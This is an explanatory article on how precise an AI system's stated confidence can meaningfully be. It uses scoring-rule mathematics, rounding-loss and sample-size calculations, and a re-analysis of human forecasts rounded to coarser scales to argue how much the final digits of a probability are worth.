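# How fine-grained an AI system's stated confidence can meaningfully be

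## What stated confidence is and how it is scored

An AI system's stated confidence is the number or phrase it gives for how likely an answer is to be right or an event is to happen. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether the European Central Bank will cut its main interest rate at its next meeting, it might reply that a cut is "likely", that the chance is 70%, or that the chance is 68%. All three replies mean that a cut is more likely than not, but they differ in granularity, which is the size of the steps between the confidence values in use. At some point the steps become so small that the last digit no longer carries information.

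A word such as "likely" is less precise than a percentage. In *Analytic Standards* (2015), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive on the language of intelligence reports, "likely" covers 55–80%, which includes both 68% and 70%. The ranges are even wider when no official list defines the words. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Listeners treat multiples of five as approximate, so they hear "70%" as "about 70%", while "68%" suggests that the speaker had a reason to prefer it to 70%. Whether an AI system ever has such a reason is an empirical question.

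Coarsening probabilities means replacing precise values with a smaller set, either by rounding or by using a list of phrases. Each range of probabilities that then counts as one value is a bin. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) counted the bins in the usual ways of expressing uncertainty about foreign policy: two for verbs such as "we judge", three for low, moderate and high confidence, seven for a phrase list like the directive's, and 101 for whole percentages.

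The objection to the extra digits is older than chatbots. Lowenthal, whose 2006 textbook on intelligence Friedman and colleagues quote, warned that numerical probabilities convey a precision that does not exist. What separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, Lowenthal asked, "beyond greater conviction"? The analyst, on this view, "is back to relying on gut feeling". That doubt concerned steps of ten points, and the step from 70% to 68% is a fifth as large. A harsher version is also possible: if forecasters lean towards overconfidence, coarsening might even improve their accuracy by reining in extreme figures. Both versions are testable, because a digit that holds only gut feeling should cost nothing to throw away. Friedman and colleagues threw digits away from 888,328 forecasts made in the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and accuracy fell. (Superforecasters,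 a name that recurs in this literature, are the top 2% of forecasters in a year of that tournament.)

### Where a confidence figure comes from

There are three ways to get a confidence figure from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The simplest is to ask for one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The model writes its reply as ordinary text, so the method allows 0.68 but doesn't favour it over 0.7.

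Confidence can also be calculated from token probabilities. A model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, an answer made of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 gets 0.54. Because this product tends to shrink as answers get longer, researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is the square root of 0.54, or about 0.73. These scores can be calculated to many decimal places, but that doesn't mean they are stable. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed, across twenty pairings of a model with a dataset, and changed the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

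People outside an AI company often cannot see its models' token probabilities. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI stopped supplying them to developers with its GPT-5 models and Anthropic never has, while Google supplies them for the twenty most likely tokens. Google may be reducing access too. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on a Google forum, a developer reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

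The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure the share of replies that agree. The number of samples determines how fine-grained this score can be. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that with ten samples, the score moves in steps of 0.1. A share of exactly 68% needs at least 25 samples, and reaching every whole percentage requires 100. Even with 100 samples, the last digit is mostly noise. If a model gives a certain answer 70% of the time, the share in 100 samples has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes about 2,100 samples.

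Drawing more samples also doesn't help with errors that a model makes every time, because agreement measures how consistently the model answers, not how often it is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs of 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. Newer models also repeat their errors. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to two of them, then drew three further answers to each question. All three repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

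### Answers and events

"70%" also means different things for different questions. Trivia questions and mathematics problems already have answers. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that a perfect system would get such questions right every time with a confidence of 1.0, so anything less reflects missing knowledge. Interest-rate decisions and next week's weather involve some chance that no amount of knowledge removes. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, even though it will look wrong three times in ten.

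Intelligence analysts also use "confidence" in another sense. In the ODNI directive, a "confidence level" describes how good the basis for a judgment is, and analysts may not state it in the same sentence as a likelihood. The two are different. For example, one can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Most research on AI systems uses "confidence" to mean the probability itself, and the word has that meaning below.

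### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency of correct answers. A system can achieve this with a single value. If it gets seven of ten factual questions right and states 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, though nobody could use those figures to find the three errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) use the same constant of 0.7 to make this point in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Similarly, a forecaster of events can be calibrated by always giving the base rate, the overall frequency with which such events happen.

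Now suppose the system uses two values. It gives 95% confidence to six answers, all of them right, and 25% to the other four, of which one is right. A reader can now see which answers are more likely to be wrong. This is discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to answers that turn out to be right than to those that turn out to be wrong. Two values are enough here to separate six of the seven right answers from the three wrong ones, and they are also close to calibrated.

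Finally, suppose the system splits the answers the same way but writes 99% for the six and 95% for the four. The ordering is as good as before, but the numbers are now dangerous, because a reader who trusts the answers marked 95% will be wrong three times out of four.

### The four scores

The Brier score is the average, over a set of questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer was right or the event happened, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the central bank cuts its rate, a 70% forecast of a cut scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a 68% forecast scores 0.1024. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.4624. So changing the last digit always changes the score on a single question, but whether the score improves or worsens depends on the outcome. Rounding loss is how much the score worsens when a whole set of forecasts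 is rounded to coarser values.

The Brier score is useful here because it is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by giving the probability they actually hold. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from writing 70%, 0.22 from writing 60% and 0.25 from writing 90%. On four-option questions, guessing blindly and stating 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used that score as the baseline for fifteen models on 200 such questions, and five did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103.

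The log score is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. If the event does not happen, a 95% forecast scores 3.00 and a 100% forecast scores infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends this harshness with the example of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet. Small differences between probabilities near 0% and 100% therefore matter far more under the log score than under the Brier score.

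AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In the two-value system, the correct answer has higher confidence in 18 pairs and ties in three, so the AUROC is 19.5/21, or 0.93.

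Expected calibration error measures only calibration. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by stated confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. For the two-value system, it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03. The result depends on the choice of bins. The overconfident system gets 0.286 if its two values have separate bins, and 0.274 if they share a bin from 90% to 100%.

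| System | Confidence given | Brier score | Log score | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% for all ten | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two-value | 95% for six, 25% for four | 0.077 | 0.256 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Overconfident | 99% for six, 95% for four | 0.271 | 0.910 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

The constant system has the best calibration error and the overconfident one shares the best AUROC, so neither measure is safe on its own. The Brier score registers both faults, and the classic decomposition that MacKay sets out separates them. With signs arranged so that lower is better:

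$$\text{Brier} = f(1-f) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (f_k - f)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (q_k - f_k)^2$$

Here *f* is the overall frequency of right answers among *N*, and bin *k* holds *N*ₖ answers with stated confidence *q*ₖ and observed frequency *f*ₖ. The first term is the score of someone who always gives the base rate, which is 0.21 in the example. The middle term, the resolution, is the credit for sorting answers into bins with different frequencies of right answers, and it is 0.135 for both the two-value system and the overconfident one. The last term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.0015 for the two-value system and 0.196 for the overconfident one.

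Extra digits can improve a score only by increasing resolution. Splitting a 70% bin into answers marked 68% and answers marked 72% helps if the answers marked 72% are really more likely to be correct. If they aren't, the split adds no information, although in a small sample chance alone will make the two frequencies differ.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated system with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would mean discarding 52% of the correct ones. Meyer and colleagues got much higher values on their trivia questions, 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, but these figures are imprecise because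 each model made only eight or nine errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Values used, told apart and relied on

One way to measure how finely a system states its confidence is to count the distinct values it uses. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B judge whether film reviews were positive or negative and give its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its replies gave exactly 95%.

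Finding out how many confidence levels a system can tell apart requires checking whether its answers were right. Merdjanovska and colleagues also computed a finer figure for each answer by weighting the digits the model might have written by their token probabilities. Across four datasets, this produced 80 to 200 times as many distinct values, raising the count from at most 12 to at least 630 on each. The finer figures gave more places to set a cut-off, but they were barely better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with average AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670. Showing directly that a system separates 68% from 70% also takes many answers, since a true difference of two points stands out at two standard errors only with roughly 4,300 answers at each figure.

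The number of values a reader can safely rely on can be smaller still. The overconfident system in the example tells two groups of answers apart very well, but its "95%" would still mislead anyone who did not know its record. A reader also usually sees only one figure, obtained with one wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request but kept the answer the same, the figure moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and the rewording alone pushed between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. Given shifts of that size, a reader has little reason to treat a single "68%" differently from "70%", although the last digit could still carry a faint signal that is detectable in the average over thousands of answers.

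## Theory: what rounding a probability costs

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability *p* but reports a rounded figure *m* instead. The event happens with frequency *p*, so the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-m)^2 + (1-p)m^2 = p(1-p) + (p-m)^2$$

The forecaster would have scored *p*(1 − *p*) on average by reporting *p*, so rounding adds (*p* − *m*)². Reporting 70% instead of 68% adds 0.0004 on average, and instead of 65% adds 0.0025. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a proposal for testing AI forecasters on prediction-market questions, uses the same identity to prove that the Brier score is proper.

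All the forecasts in a bin become the same *m*, and the average cost over the bin has two parts:

$$\text{average of } (p-m)^2 = \text{variance of } p \text{ in the bin} + (\bar{p}-m)^2$$

Here *p̄* is the mean of the forecasts in the bin, and the variance is their average squared distance from that mean. The first part comes from giving different forecasts the same figure. The second depends on how far that figure, *m*, is from the mean, and is zero when the two are equal. For example, if most of the forecasts between 60% and 80% are close to 62%, calling them all 70% adds about 0.006 more than calling them all 62% would.

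If the forecasts are spread evenly over a bin of width *w* and *m* is the midpoint, the second part is zero and the variance is *w*²/12. The table below applies this to forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Without rounding, these forecasts score 0.167, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%, an improvement of 0.083. The third column shows how much of that improvement remains on each scale. The log-score column assumes that every forecast is rounded to the midpoint of its bin.

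| Scale | Brier loss | Share of Brier value kept | Log-score loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 point | 0.00001 | 99.99% | 0.00006 |
| Steps of 5 points | 0.0002 | 99.75% | 0.001 |
| Steps of 10 points | 0.0008 | 99% | 0.004 |
| Seven equal bins | 0.0017 | 98% | 0.007 |
| Three equal bins | 0.009 | 89% | 0.031 |
| Two equal bins | 0.021 | 75% | 0.062 |

With *K* equal bins, the share kept is 1 − 1/*K*². Two bins keep three quarters of a perfectly precise forecaster's value, and ten bins keep 99%, so steps finer than ten points can add only the last 1%. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, an essay defending precise estimates, Gregory Lewis warns that rounding percentages to the nearest ten loses half the information. Rounding does remove one of the two digits, but the first digit adds about a hundred times as much value as the second.

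Lewis has a better point about figures used in further calculations. If someone estimates the value of famine relief by multiplying several guesses, rounding a 12% risk of famine to 10% lowers the final answer by a sixth, and other rounded inputs can add to the error.

The losses in the table also depend on the assumption that the stated probabilities are evenly spread. Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points loses nothing if a system only states 80%, 90% or 95%, which is one reason losses measured on real forecasts differ from those in the table.

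### The ends of the scale

Under the Brier score, the loss from rounding a forecast *p* to its bin's midpoint *m* depends only on the distance between them. With seven equal bins, the lowest bin's midpoint is 7.1% and the middle bin's is 50%. Rounding a 1% forecast to 7.1% gives a loss of 0.0038, nearly the same as the 0.0036 from rounding a 56% forecast to 50%. Under the log score, the losses are 0.044 and 0.007, so the first is about six times as large as the second.

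The general reason, given by MacKay, is that a small error *d* adds an expected penalty of *d*² under the Brier score but *d*²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) under the log score, and the second expression is 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. Rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 points also turns 1% into 0%. This adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier penalty, but one such event in a hundred still happens, and the log score is then infinite. Anyone who rounds forecasts and cares about the log score therefore needs a minimum and maximum permitted value, such as 1% and 99%.

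Another option is to round in steps of log-odds instead of percentage points. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, log-odds are measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds. One bit takes a forecast from 50% to 67%, and another takes it to 80%. Near the end of the scale, one bit takes a forecast from 1% to about 2%. Moving 1% to 7.1% is a change of 2.9 bits, while moving 56% to 50% is a change of 0.35 bits.

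*precision of sets of forecasts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that precision should always be measured in log-odds. Its example is that bins of 5 points treat 96% and 99.99999% as alike, although the second expresses vastly more certainty. A commenter replied that the right measure depends on the scoring rule, and the arithmetic supports this. Under the Brier score, shifting a forecast by a given number of percentage points worsens the expected score by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Even under the log score, equal steps in log-odds are too fine near 0% and 100%. Moving a 50% forecast up by one bit worsens the expected log score by 0.059, while moving a 1% forecast up by one bit worsens it by 0.003, so most of the fine distinctions at the ends are worth little on average. Steps with an equal effect on the expected log score would be about a fifth as wide in percentage points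 at 1% as at 50%, whereas equal log-odds steps are about a twenty-fifth as wide.

So if the log score is the right measure, it makes sense for a scale to allow 1%, 2% and 5% at the bottom but only multiples of 5% or 10% in the middle. A much finer scale is justified only for particular decisions in which the difference between, say, one chance in a thousand and one in ten thousand matters a great deal.

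### Noisy judgement

So far, the forecaster has known *p* exactly. Suppose instead that each stated figure is *p* plus a random error that averages zero, has standard deviation *s* and is unrelated to *p*. By the same algebra as before, the error adds *s*² to the expected Brier score. Noise therefore raises the score as much as rounding to steps of width *w* when *s*² = *w*²/12, or when *w* is about 3.5 times *s*. Noise of 5 points adds 0.0025, as much as rounding exact probabilities to steps of about 17 points, which leaves only about six possible values.

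Halving a system's noise from 5 points to 2.5, for example by averaging four independent replies to the same question, would gain 0.0019. That is more than twice what a noiseless forecaster would gain by switching from steps of 10 points to exact figures.

Rounding adds error to a forecast without removing the noise already in it. If a forecaster with 5 points of noise also rounds to the nearest 10 points, the total loss rises from 0.0025 to about 0.0033. The forecaster therefore shouldn't round to steps of 17 points on the grounds that anything finer is lost in the noise.

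Lewis makes the same case without the algebra. Someone who hesitates between 10% and 15%, and leans towards 10%, might say 12%. Rounding that to 10% loses the information about which way they lean. Lewis grants that even superforecasters almost certainly can't reliably tell a 42% chance from a 43% chance. Still, events given 43% may happen slightly more often than events given 42%, even if nobody has enough data to show it for that pair. On this view, rounding would help only if people had a small number of discrete levels of confidence and everything between them was noise. Lewis finds it much more plausible that people's estimates contain some error, which gradually shrinks as they become more skilled.

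A comment on the LessWrong post shows why sharp levels are hard to defend. In the post, a hypothetical forecaster called Omar gives probabilities to five decimal places, although events he puts at 5% and 15% happen equally often. The same is supposed to hold for any two forecasts within 10 points of each other. The commenter pointed out that this can't be true across the whole scale. If events Omar puts at 25% happen more often than those he puts at 5%, the ones he puts at 15% can't match both.

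Lewis's argument is about people, and it is less certain to hold for language models. Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on film reviews, so it looks like a system with a few discrete levels, at least in its written output.

Rounding is a poor remedy for noise and also a poor way to warn a reader about it, since "10%" might be an exact figure or a rough one. Lewis proposes instead stating an estimate's resilience, meaning how far it would probably move with more work. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a famine at 12% and add that another five hours of research would probably shift the figure by 6 percentage points. This preserves the best estimate and lets the reader judge how much weight to put on it.

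### When coarsening helps

Lewis also holds that rounding can't be expected to make a forecaster more accurate. That is true if the forecaster is calibrated, but not in general. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, a note on checking weather forecasts, worked out what happens to any set of forecasts when each bin takes the mean of the forecasts inside it. The change in the Brier score is twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within the bins, minus the variance of the forecasts within the bins. This can be rewritten as

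$$\text{rounding loss} = (2b - 1) \times \text{variance of forecasts within bins}$$

where *b* is the slope within the bins, or how many points the frequency of the event rises for each extra point of stated probability. A calibrated forecaster has a slope of 1, and the formula gives the loss derived above. If the final digits are pure jitter, the slope is 0 and rounding improves the score by the same amount. The break-even point is a slope of one half.

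In between, the digits carry real information but overstate the differences between events. If events given 72% happen only half a percentage point more often than events given 70%, the slope is a quarter, so rounding would improve the score. Shrinking the gap between the two forecasts to half a percentage point would improve it more.

The formula also shows when Lewis is right about noise. If the underlying probabilities are spread smoothly over a range much wider than the noise, errors in the two directions roughly balance, and events given 72% are about two points more likely than events given 70%. The slope then stays close to 1 even if individual forecasts are unreliable. It falls when the underlying probabilities cluster at a few values and noise scatters the forecasts around them. Lewis considers such discrete levels implausible.

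Stephenson and colleagues tried their method on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The forecasts combined seven climate models and had a Brier score of 0.19. Sorting them into a few bins made the score up to 25% worse, so coarse bins discarded a lot of the information in these forecasts.

Coarsening can also help by making extreme figures less extreme. If a system says 99% and is right 90% of the time, its expected Brier score on those answers is 0.0081 + 0.09 = 0.0981. Moving the figure to 93%, the midpoint of the top one of seven equal bins, reduces the score to 0.0909. The log score also improves, from 0.47 to 0.33. The move helps because 93% is closer than 99% to the true accuracy, as it would be for any true accuracy below 96%, the halfway point. If the system were right 98% of the time, the same move would worsen both scores.

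The direction of rounding also matters. Rounding the same 99% to the nearest 5 points gives 100%, which worsens the Brier score to 0.1 and makes the log score infinite as soon as one answer is wrong. The earlier improvement came from lowering the figure, not from using fewer values. Someone who knew the system's record could do better than either form of rounding by changing every "99%" to "90%" and leaving its other figures alone.

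Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, put this in general terms. Under any proper score, a forecaster's loss is the sum of a calibration part (the penalty for miscalibration) and a refinement part, which is the lowest loss anyone could achieve with the same bins by choosing each bin's probability in hindsight. Merging bins can reduce the calibration part but never the refinement part, because anyone free to choose a probability for each of two bins can choose the same one for both. The harsher objection to precise numbers, that coarsening might improve accuracy by restraining overconfident forecasters, is therefore an argument for recalibration. Coarsening remains a reasonable stopgap when nobody has the records that recalibration requires.

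### How many questions a test needs

Losses as small as those in the table are hard to detect, because the outcome of each question affects the scores so much. MacKay imagines two forecasters, one who knows the true probability of every event and one who is always 10 points off. The second still has about a 16% chance of getting the better score over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

Comparing rounded and unrounded forecasts on the same questions removes much of this luck, but not all of it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that for two forecasts *b* and *p* of an event with true probability *q*, the difference in Brier scores has variance 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)². For evenly spread forecasts and small steps of width *w*, this variance averages *w*²/18. With steps of 5 points, the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.012, nearly 60 times the average loss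 of 0.0002 that a test is meant to detect.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, it becomes

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{w^2/18}{(w^2/12)^2} \approx \frac{63}{w^2}$$

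Detecting the loss from rounding to the nearest 5 points therefore takes about 25,000 questions. It takes about 3,100 for seven bins, about 6,300 for rounding to the nearest 10 points, and about 630,000 for rounding to whole percentages. Foresight Arena stores forecasts in hundredths of a percentage point, and its designers plan to collect about 350 forecasts from each AI system. Showing that the hundredths digit improves the score would take about 63 million questions.

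The number of questions needed can be smaller or larger than these figures. If most of the forecasts are near 5% or 95%, outcomes vary less, and about 7,000 questions are enough for steps of 5 points. More questions are needed when many of them are related, because forecasts about the same election or war tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test, which would take about nine times as many questions to offset.

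Studies of AI forecasting are usually far smaller. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better after deliberating, using 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. In two of its set-ups, the smallest effects on log score it could reliably detect were 0.023 and 0.047, while rounding forecasts to seven bins would worsen the score by only 0.007. Reliably detecting the loss in Brier score from rounding every forecast to 25% or 75% takes about 230 questions, slightly more than the study used.

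A study that rounds a few hundred forecasts and finds no significant loss is therefore very weak evidence that the removed digits carried no information. Lewis raises this objection to the usual reading of the research on human forecasters. The losses reported in that research are larger when the rounding is coarser and when the forecaster is more skilled. Lewis argues that we would expect this pattern if the smaller losses were also real but the tests had missed them.

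Rounding worsens the score if the slope within the bins is above one half. A researcher who only wants to know whether the digits carry any information can test whether the slope is above zero. A calibrated forecaster's slope of 1 is twice as far from zero as it is from one half, so this test needs a quarter as many questions as testing against one half, or about 6,300 for bins of 5 points.

### Who is harmed by a coarse report

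Rounding makes no difference to most decisions and a substantial difference to a few, which average scores don't show. Suppose that checking an AI system's answer takes five minutes and that an undetected error wastes 100 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile when confidence is below 95%. If a seven-bin scale rounds a calibrated 99% to 93%, the reader spends five minutes on a check that saves one minute on average. Now suppose that an undetected error wastes only 25 minutes. The threshold falls to 80%, so the reader skips the check at either 93% or 99%, and the rounding makes no difference.

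A coarse report can therefore harm only readers whose threshold for acting lies inside the bin. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes the same point with a score built for a single threshold, which is the same for any two forecasts on the same side of it. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) give an example of combining two sources in *Every pooling rule has its world*. If one source gives 30% and the other 80%, the rules they compare produce combined figures from 55% to 86%. Someone who acts on anything above 50% would act whichever rule was used, while someone with a threshold of 70% would act under some rules but not others.

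If the losses are scaled so that acting needlessly has a loss of *c* and failing to act when necessary has a loss of 1 − *c*, the reader should act when the probability is above *c*. When *c* lies between the true probability *p* and the rounded figure *m*, the reader makes the wrong choice, which adds |*p* − *c*| to the expected loss. Otherwise rounding adds no loss. Averaging the added loss over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives (*p* − *m*)²/2, half the Brier loss from the start of this section.

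Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) set out the general result in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. Apart from a constant factor, the Brier score is the average loss of decision-makers whose thresholds are spread evenly over probabilities, and the log score is the average loss when they are spread evenly over log-odds. Choosing between the two scores therefore partly means guessing who will use the forecasts. The log score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, so it suits readers who worry about rare disasters.

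If thresholds and forecasts are evenly spread, rounding forecasts to the nearest 10 points changes one decision in 40, and rounding to the nearest 5 changes one in 80. The changed decisions are the closest calls, where the wrong choice does the least harm.

Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, reached similar conclusions about decision-makers who also have other evidence. In one example, a referee sorts players into a few categories by how often they commit fouls, then combines the category with an imperfect view of the incident. They proved that when the categories are chosen optimally, adding another never makes the decisions worse. In their numerical example, decisions improved greatly when one category became two. With many categories, the remaining loss is roughly the 1/(12*K*²) in the table above, multiplied by a factor that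 depends on how serious each kind of error is and how good the view is. When the two kinds of error were equally serious and the prior probabilities were evenly spread, the best three or four categories were closer to 50% than equal spacing would put them.

Real thresholds are rarely spread evenly. Flores and colleagues discuss a complaint from medicine that the Brier score averages over thresholds no doctor would use, and propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. Rounding can be much more harmful within such a range than the table suggests. If a two-value scale reports every probability below one half as 25%, every doctor with a threshold between 5% and 20% will treat every patient, including those whose risk is 1%. A two-value scale could serve these doctors well if they all used a threshold of 10% and the scale divided patients there. But a chatbot's developer usually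 doesn't know its readers' thresholds and so can't place the boundaries to suit them. Readers who receive the finer figure can round it themselves.

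## Human forecasts re-scored after rounding

The largest test of how much fine distinctions in probability add to accuracy used existing forecasts. Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers in the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for questions from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues kept only forecasts on yes-or-no questions by people who made at least 25 forecasts in a year, which left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions. They scored these forecasts as submitted, then rounded them to coarser values and scored them again.

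The study rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With two bins, which represent verbs such as "we judge", every forecast becomes 25% or 75%. With three, which represent confidence levels, it becomes 16.7%, 50% or 83.3%. The study also tried seven equal bins and the seven unequal bins from the ODNI directive's official list of phrases. Rounding to the average forecast in each bin instead of the midpoint didn't change the findings.

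The 888,328 forecasts are far from independent because hundreds of people answered the same questions, often more than once. One surprising event could worsen the scores of thousands of forecasts. Friedman and colleagues therefore averaged each group's scores on each question and treated the question as a single observation, which reduced their sample to 380 questions.

By the earlier calculation, detecting the loss from seven equal bins would take about 3,100 questions with a single forecaster, but it can take fewer with a crowd. On any one question, rounding raises some people's forecasts and lowers others', so much of the luck in how the event turns out cancels when the scores are averaged. A test of one AI system that gives one forecast per question doesn't have this advantage.

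### What rounding cost

The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became, as a percentage of the original score on each question.

| Group | Official seven-phrase list | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, mean | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| All forecasters, median | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters, mean | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
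| Superforecasters, median | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding to the official list worsened forecasters' scores by less than 1% overall. A 0.7% loss would raise their average score from 0.153 to 0.154. The loss was consistent enough across questions to be statistically significant, so the discarded digits contained a little information. Rounding to two or three bins worsened scores much more. Even the least accurate group, people who had no training and worked alone, lost an average of 15% with two bins and 5.9% with three, compared with 0.5% under the official list.

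Friedman and colleagues conclude that the usual phrases "systematically" sacrifice accuracy. The losses were regular, but they included both a loss of a third and a loss of less than a hundredth. An intelligence agency that moved from "we judge" to the seven phrases would gain far more than one that moved from the seven phrases to percentages, unless its analysts were as good as superforecasters.

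The superforecasters' 562% loss is an average of percentages worked out separately for each question, and some of those percentages are huge because the original score was close to zero. It can't be the increase in their average Brier score, which was 0.093 before rounding. A 562% increase would raise that to about 0.62, but someone who only says 25% or 75% can't score worse than 0.5625, even if they are on the wrong side every time.

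For example, suppose nearly everyone gives a very low probability to an event that doesn't happen, and the group's average score is 0.005. Rounding every forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, a loss of 1,150%. On a harder question, rounding raises the score from 0.250 to 0.260, a loss of 4%. The mean of the two percentages is 577%, but the average score across both questions is only 26% worse.

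The median of 141.7% is less sensitive to the easiest questions, but it is still a percentage of a small number. Rounding to two bins moves a forecast by at most 25 percentage points, so it can add at most 0.0625 Brier points to a calibrated forecaster's expected score, or two thirds of the superforecasters' average. Seven equal bins can add at most 0.0051, or about 5.5% of that average, which is far below the table's mean loss of 40.4%. Superforecasters did lose more than other people, but the table's mean figures exaggerate how much worse their forecasts would have been overall.

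(A later book chapter, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, gives the superforecasters' mean loss with seven equal bins as 10.4%. That is probably a misprint, since the journal article's 40.4% fits better with its separate results for different parts of the scale.)

### Why the official list did better than equal bins

The official list and the seven equal bins both allow seven values, but superforecasters lost less accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to the official list. Their median loss was 1.7% with the official list, compared with 10.2% with the equal bins, and their mean loss was 6.1%, compared with 40.4%. About five sixths of the loss with equal bins therefore came from where the bins were, rather than from having only seven.

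The official bins are narrow at the ends of the scale and mostly wide elsewhere. "Remote" covers 1–5% and "almost certain" covers 95–99%, while "unlikely" covers 20–45% and "likely" is just as wide. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an early draft of the study, reports that the intelligence agencies expanded their list from five terms to seven in 2007. The Director of National Intelligence made the ranges unequal in 2015 so that analysts could identify extreme probabilities more precisely.

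Real forecasts cluster near 0% and 100%, and 19% of those in the tournament were exactly 0% or 100%. The lowest of seven equal bins turns 0% into 7.1%, which adds 0.0051 to the Brier score if the event doesn't happen, while the official list turns it into about 3%, which adds 0.0009. If forecasts were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the official list would add 0.0033 to a calibrated forecaster's score, about twice as much as seven equal bins.

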